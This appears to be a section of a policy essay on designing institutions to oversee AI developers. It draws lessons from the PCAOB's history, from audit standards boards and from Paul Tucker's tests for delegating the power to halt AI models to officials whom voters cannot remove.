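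An overseer drifts when she gradually comes to pursue goals the legislature never gave her. This should be visible in the written reasons for her decisions. If her legal mandate is to prevent catastrophes and she increasingly cites copyright or political bias to justify halts, she has drifted, even if the public likes the results. She may also drift towards caution if she mainly wants to avoid blame for a disaster.

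### The regulator that followed Enron

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Before Congress created it, the profession had regulated itself for more than 50 years, according to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*. Large firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte approved Arthur Andersen's quality controls around the time Andersen's client Enron collapsed. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave the PCAOB power to write auditing standards, inspect audits and punish auditors.

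Listed companies and brokers pay for the PCAOB through a compulsory levy, so an audit firm cannot punish it by withholding money. But the SEC must approve its budget and the levy every year. In January 2026, the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before (SEC, 2026). That budget reduced the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' pay by 42%.

The SEC could originally remove PCAOB members only for serious misconduct or neglect. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court assumed that the president could likewise remove SEC commissioners only for cause, and held by five to four that the two layers of protection together left the president too little control. The Court struck down the PCAOB members' protection but left the board in place, and the SEC has since been able to dismiss members at will.

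The SEC used that power in June 2021, when its new chair was Gary Gensler. It dismissed the PCAOB's chair, William Duhnke, 16 months before his term ended, and sought candidates for all five seats. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. SEC ousts head of accounting watchdog* (2021) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had urged the SEC to replace the board, which they said was failing to oversee audit firms. Commissioners Peirce and Roisman voted against the dismissal. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce and Commissioner Roisman on The Commission’s Actions* (2021), they accepted that the SEC needed no cause but called this "a troubling precedent". They feared that every new administration would replace the board, although Congress had given its members staggered terms.

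Something similar happened after the next change of administration. President Trump had already proposed in 2020 to fold the PCAOB into the SEC by 2022, according to JD Supra's *Chair Gensler Overhauls PCAOB* (2021). In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have done so, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins. In January 2026, the SEC (2026) appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members, and only one existing member stayed.

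Logothetis had worked for 40 years at EY, another of the Big Four, so he knows how audits can go wrong, but he also belongs to the profession he now supervises. He told staff to prepare a request for public comment on a delayed standard for audit firms' quality control. The request would probably ask which of the standard's requirements are unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). In August, Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reported that the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. In March, National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggested that a new enforcement group at the SEC might take over much of the PCAOB's work against auditors.

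These changes are not enough to show capture. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB reorganized its enforcement staff in November into five specialized units, including a "Super Intelligence Unit". A regulator that intended to stop pursuing auditors would have little reason to do this. It would be better evidence of capture if EY or the other large firms started to get milder treatment than small firms for similar faults.

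The power to dismiss board members can reduce capture or increase it. If Duhnke's critics were right that he did too little, his dismissal corrected a lax regulator. But later administrations could use the same power to remove strict members, and audit firms know that a strict board may last only until the next election.

### Whether inspections improved audits

Inspections probably improved audits. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied audits of the controls that companies use to prevent accounting errors. After inspectors found more faults in an audit firm's work, the firm more often told clients that their controls were inadequate. The additional warnings went to clients that deserved them, so the auditors were not just protecting themselves by warning everybody.

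Auditors outside the United States provide another comparison, because some governments refused to admit PCAOB inspectors. Where inspectors had access, auditors gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups of auditors showed no observable difference before inspections began, so it is less likely that the better auditors simply worked in countries that allowed inspections.

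There were good reasons to expect less from inspections. DeFond and Lennox point out that inspectors do not choose audits at random, so a firm may dismiss a fault as an exception and correct only that audit. And inspectors mostly criticize auditors for gathering too little evidence, which doesn't mean the client's accounts were wrong.

Inspection results may also influence which auditors get hired. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that company directors responsible for choosing auditors use inspection reports to compare firms. Public inspection results for AI auditors could similarly help buyers find a careful auditor, but they would not solve the problem of developers who want a lenient one.

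It is harder to tell whether audits are still improving. The table gives the share of inspected Big Four audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), and the last figure comes from *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
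|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient Big Four audits | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The rate rose sharply after the SEC replaced the board in 2021 and fell sharply in 2025, when Williams left. Auditors' work may have worsened during the pandemic and improved since. Or inspectors may have become stricter and then more lenient, or chosen different audits to inspect. The figures don't show which explanation is right, because they depend on how inspectors choose and judge audits as well as on the auditors' work.

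Brundage and colleagues propose a "PCAOB-for-AI" that could accredit auditors, revoke their credentials and fine them. If this regulator reported fewer faulty audits every year, the audits might be improving or the regulator might be becoming more lenient. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having a second auditor with equal access repeat some audits. If the second auditor kept finding faults while the regulator reported fewer, the regulator would probably have become more lenient.

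### A standards board for AI audits

An inspector needs a standard to judge an audit against, and AI auditing has too many competing ones. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that existing frameworks differ on what an audit should cover, what it should measure and how. In July 2025, BSI, the UK's national standards body, published another standard, for organizations that audit how companies govern AI. It said the standard would protect buyers from a "wild west" of unchecked auditors (BSI, 2025).

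Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that more fixed standards could worsen the confusion. A standard written for today's models may be inadequate in a year. Developers may also train a model on a published test, deliberately or not, and a numerical limit on risk encourages them to get as close to the limit as they can. The 2024 version of the paper went further, calling the creation of auditing standards "actively harmful". The 2025 version mainly criticizes how organizations now create them.

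The proposed solution is a permanent board that keeps revising the standards. Its auditors would examine how a company collects data, trains models and monitors them after release, and whether employees can safely report problems. An auditor would have to report a serious fault even if the company fixed it before release, because the fault is evidence of how the company works. Auditors could sign confidentiality agreements, but the agreements would be public, so readers would know what an auditor might have left out.

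Manheim and colleagues want AI companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies to design the board together. They also want people harmed by AI systems to help decide what audits cover. They leave the board's powers open. It might only publish standards, or it might also accredit auditors, run some tests itself and collect audit results.

The proposal is inconsistent about whether the board could stop a model. In one passage, Manheim and colleagues say audits should establish facts and leave requirements to regulators and lawmakers. In another, they say standards bodies should define tests a model must pass before its development or release can continue. A board with that power would itself be an overseer, and would need protection from pressure and somebody to supervise it.

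The obvious objection to the board is that industry would take part in it. Developers know things the board needs to know, but they also benefit from weak standards. Manheim and colleagues admit that a board would not by itself solve the problem of capture, and they do not settle who would pay for it. One of their models is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules. In 1994 it planned to make companies count employees' stock options as an expense. Companies protested, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan, and the accounting board retreated. It imposed the rule only in 2004, after the Enron scandal.

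The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers a partial remedy by reserving exactly two of the PCAOB's five seats for current or former certified public accountants. An AI board could similarly reserve two seats for people who have worked at developers. These members could explain how companies build and test models, but could not win a vote by themselves.

A lack of government backing also weakens a voluntary board. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns that New York City's law on bias audits encourages auditors to meet only its minimum rules on independence. A voluntary board could recommend stricter rules, but auditors who followed them might lose clients to those who did not. Farley and Lansang (2025) therefore want the government to require AI audits and oversee the professionals who carry them out.

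### Paul Tucker's tests for an AI halt

Tucker thinks good results are not enough to justify giving power to officials whom voters cannot remove. In his view, every institution sometimes fails badly, and people will accept it afterwards only if its design respects their political values. His article and his 2018 book, *Unelected Power*, give several tests for such delegation. A central bank with an inflation target passes most of them, while the results for an AI overseer who could halt a model are more mixed.

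Delegation must solve a real commitment problem. An overseer of AI does this when the government would otherwise back down from stopping a finished model, as in the halting example. The overseer is less necessary when the harm is so large or visible that the government would stop the model anyway.

The public must also have reasonably stable preferences about the goal. People will probably always want to prevent a catastrophe, but the risk they would accept for better medicine may change after a single accident or cure. This is another reason to insulate the findings about danger but not the choice of how much risk to allow.

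Tucker would delegate only where officials have tools they can expect to work. Halting a model works well when it runs on the developer's own computers, but does little if anyone can already download it or if customers can switch to an equally dangerous one abroad.

Officials whom voters cannot remove should not make major choices about society's values or about who gains and loses. Halting a widely used model would hurt its customers and might let a rival take over its market. An overseer who applied a limit set by the legislature would come closer to meeting this standard than one who weighed those effects herself.

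Legislators need to understand what they have delegated so that they can ask useful questions about it and explain it to voters. Tucker expects that they could explain why low inflation is good, but doubts that they could explain the equilibrium interest rate in a monetary policy formula. Similarly, they could explain a ban on models that would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, but would struggle to explain why a model must score below 40% on a particular test.

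His theory also relies on officials who want the respect of the public and their peers. In AI, an overseer's peers may include the developers' staff, and wanting their respect could lead to capture. It would help if the overseer's peers also included specialists in public health, aviation or banking.

### A goal that others can monitor

The hardest of Tucker's tests for an AI overseer to meet is having a clear goal that others can monitor. Tucker contrasts a rule that banks must hold capital worth at least a fixed share of their assets with a standard that they must act "prudently". A rule can set the goal and still leave the official free to choose the means, as an inflation target does. "Prevent AI catastrophes" would be a poor goal because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to judge from them whether the overseer is doing her job.

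The legislature could instead define the goal as a reproducible result. For example, the law could forbid releasing a model if independent testers with full access can use it to complete certain steps towards a weapon within a fixed time. A second team could then check whether the overseer had applied the law correctly. This would also reconcile Tucker's wish for a clear goal with Manheim and colleagues' wish for flexible standards, since a board could keep revising the tests while the legislature kept control of the limit.

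Events more frequent than catastrophes could test the overseer's judgement. Suppose she approves 20 models and puts the chance of a serious security incident within a year at 5% for each. She should expect about one incident. If the incidents are unrelated and her estimates are right, the chance of five or more is only about 1 in 400, so five incidents would be strong evidence that she was too optimistic. But someone who is good at predicting security incidents may still be bad at predicting catastrophes.

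An overseer who can halt models therefore meets the test only if her power is fairly narrow. She would need a limit that legislators can explain and a finding that others can repeat. A general power to stop any model she considers too dangerous would fail the test, because nobody could tell whether she had used it well.

### Accountability without control of single decisions

Tucker separates two kinds of accountability. Officials answer to the legislature for how they use their power, and legislators answer to voters for having given it to them. Several mechanisms can support both kinds without letting politicians decide each case, but some of them make a halt less credible.

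Suppose an overseer would halt an unsafe model 80% of the time, and a check on the overseer, such as a court, cancels a share d of those halts. The developer then expects a halt with probability 0.8(1 − d). It does the safety work only if this probability is above 0.4, so d must be below 0.5. The developer's incentive therefore depends on how often the check cancels justified halts. A court that overturned 60% of mistaken halts but only 10% of justified ones would leave the developer facing a 72% chance of a halt if its model were unsafe.

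| Device | What it can correct or reveal | Effect on the threat of a justified halt |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Drift and unequal treatment | None, if secrecy rules do not delay the order |
| Court review | Unlawful orders and unfair procedure | Weaker if the court suspends orders while it decides |
| Expiry date | A law that no longer serves its purpose | Weaker as the date approaches |
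| Legislative audit | Waste, slow work and skipped inspections | None, if auditors examine only closed cases |
| Open override | A mistaken halt or an emergency | Weaker if an override costs politicians little |

Publishing reasons has few disadvantages if the overseer removes details that would help an attacker. By contrast, the PCAOB must by law keep its disciplinary cases confidential until they end. According to the National Law Review, the SEC's chief accountant has complained that audit firms "slow roll" these cases, so the public learns of them only years later. An AI overseer could publish a short statement each time it orders a halt or decides against one after a serious warning.

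Courts are better at judging whether an official stayed within the law than whether a model is dangerous. *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority* (Perera, 2026) reports that three accountants in Southeast Asia sued the PCAOB in November 2026 for requiring them to fly to Washington at their own expense or face sanctions. A court can decide whether Congress allowed that requirement without repeating the accountants' audits. But litigation may slow an overseer even if it is not a party to the case. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people whom the SEC accuses of fraud can demand a jury before paying a penalty. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 40 completed PCAOB cases about the performance of audits that year, only 10 of them after the ruling. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the PCAOB was cautious about a similar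 challenge. If an overseer orders an AI developer to halt, a quick hearing with the order still in force would protect the developer's rights without letting it win by delay.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law that may have outlived its usefulness, which is attractive when the technology changes this quickly. But a developer whose model will be ready just after the date may gamble that the law will lapse. If it thinks the chance of a lapse is above one half, the threat in the example no longer works. Expiry also favours opponents of the law, who only have to block a renewal. Legislators could reduce the problem by voting on renewal a year or two early and letting existing halts continue even if the law expires.

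In a legislative audit, auditors check whether the overseer follows her mandate and uses her money well, without reopening her decisions. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditor review the Act's scheme every year. Such reviews could expose capture if the auditors compared how the overseer treated different developers. The reviews would weaken her only if legislators used them to question her about a halt that was still in force.

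An open override endangers credibility more than the other devices do, because its purpose is to cancel halts. As in Lohmann's model of the central bank, the threat of a halt can still be credible if using the override does politicians enough political damage. A public vote in the legislature probably would, whereas a minister's private telephone call would do almost none.

The SEC can openly override the PCAOB, because it must approve the PCAOB's rules and can reduce or cancel its penalties. But the SEC also has power over the board's budget and its members' jobs and pay, which lets it influence many cases at once without publicly overturning any of them. A legislature that wanted to be able to correct an AI overseer could give itself the power to override decisions openly without taking the other powers, for example by fixing the overseer's budget and pay for the whole term.
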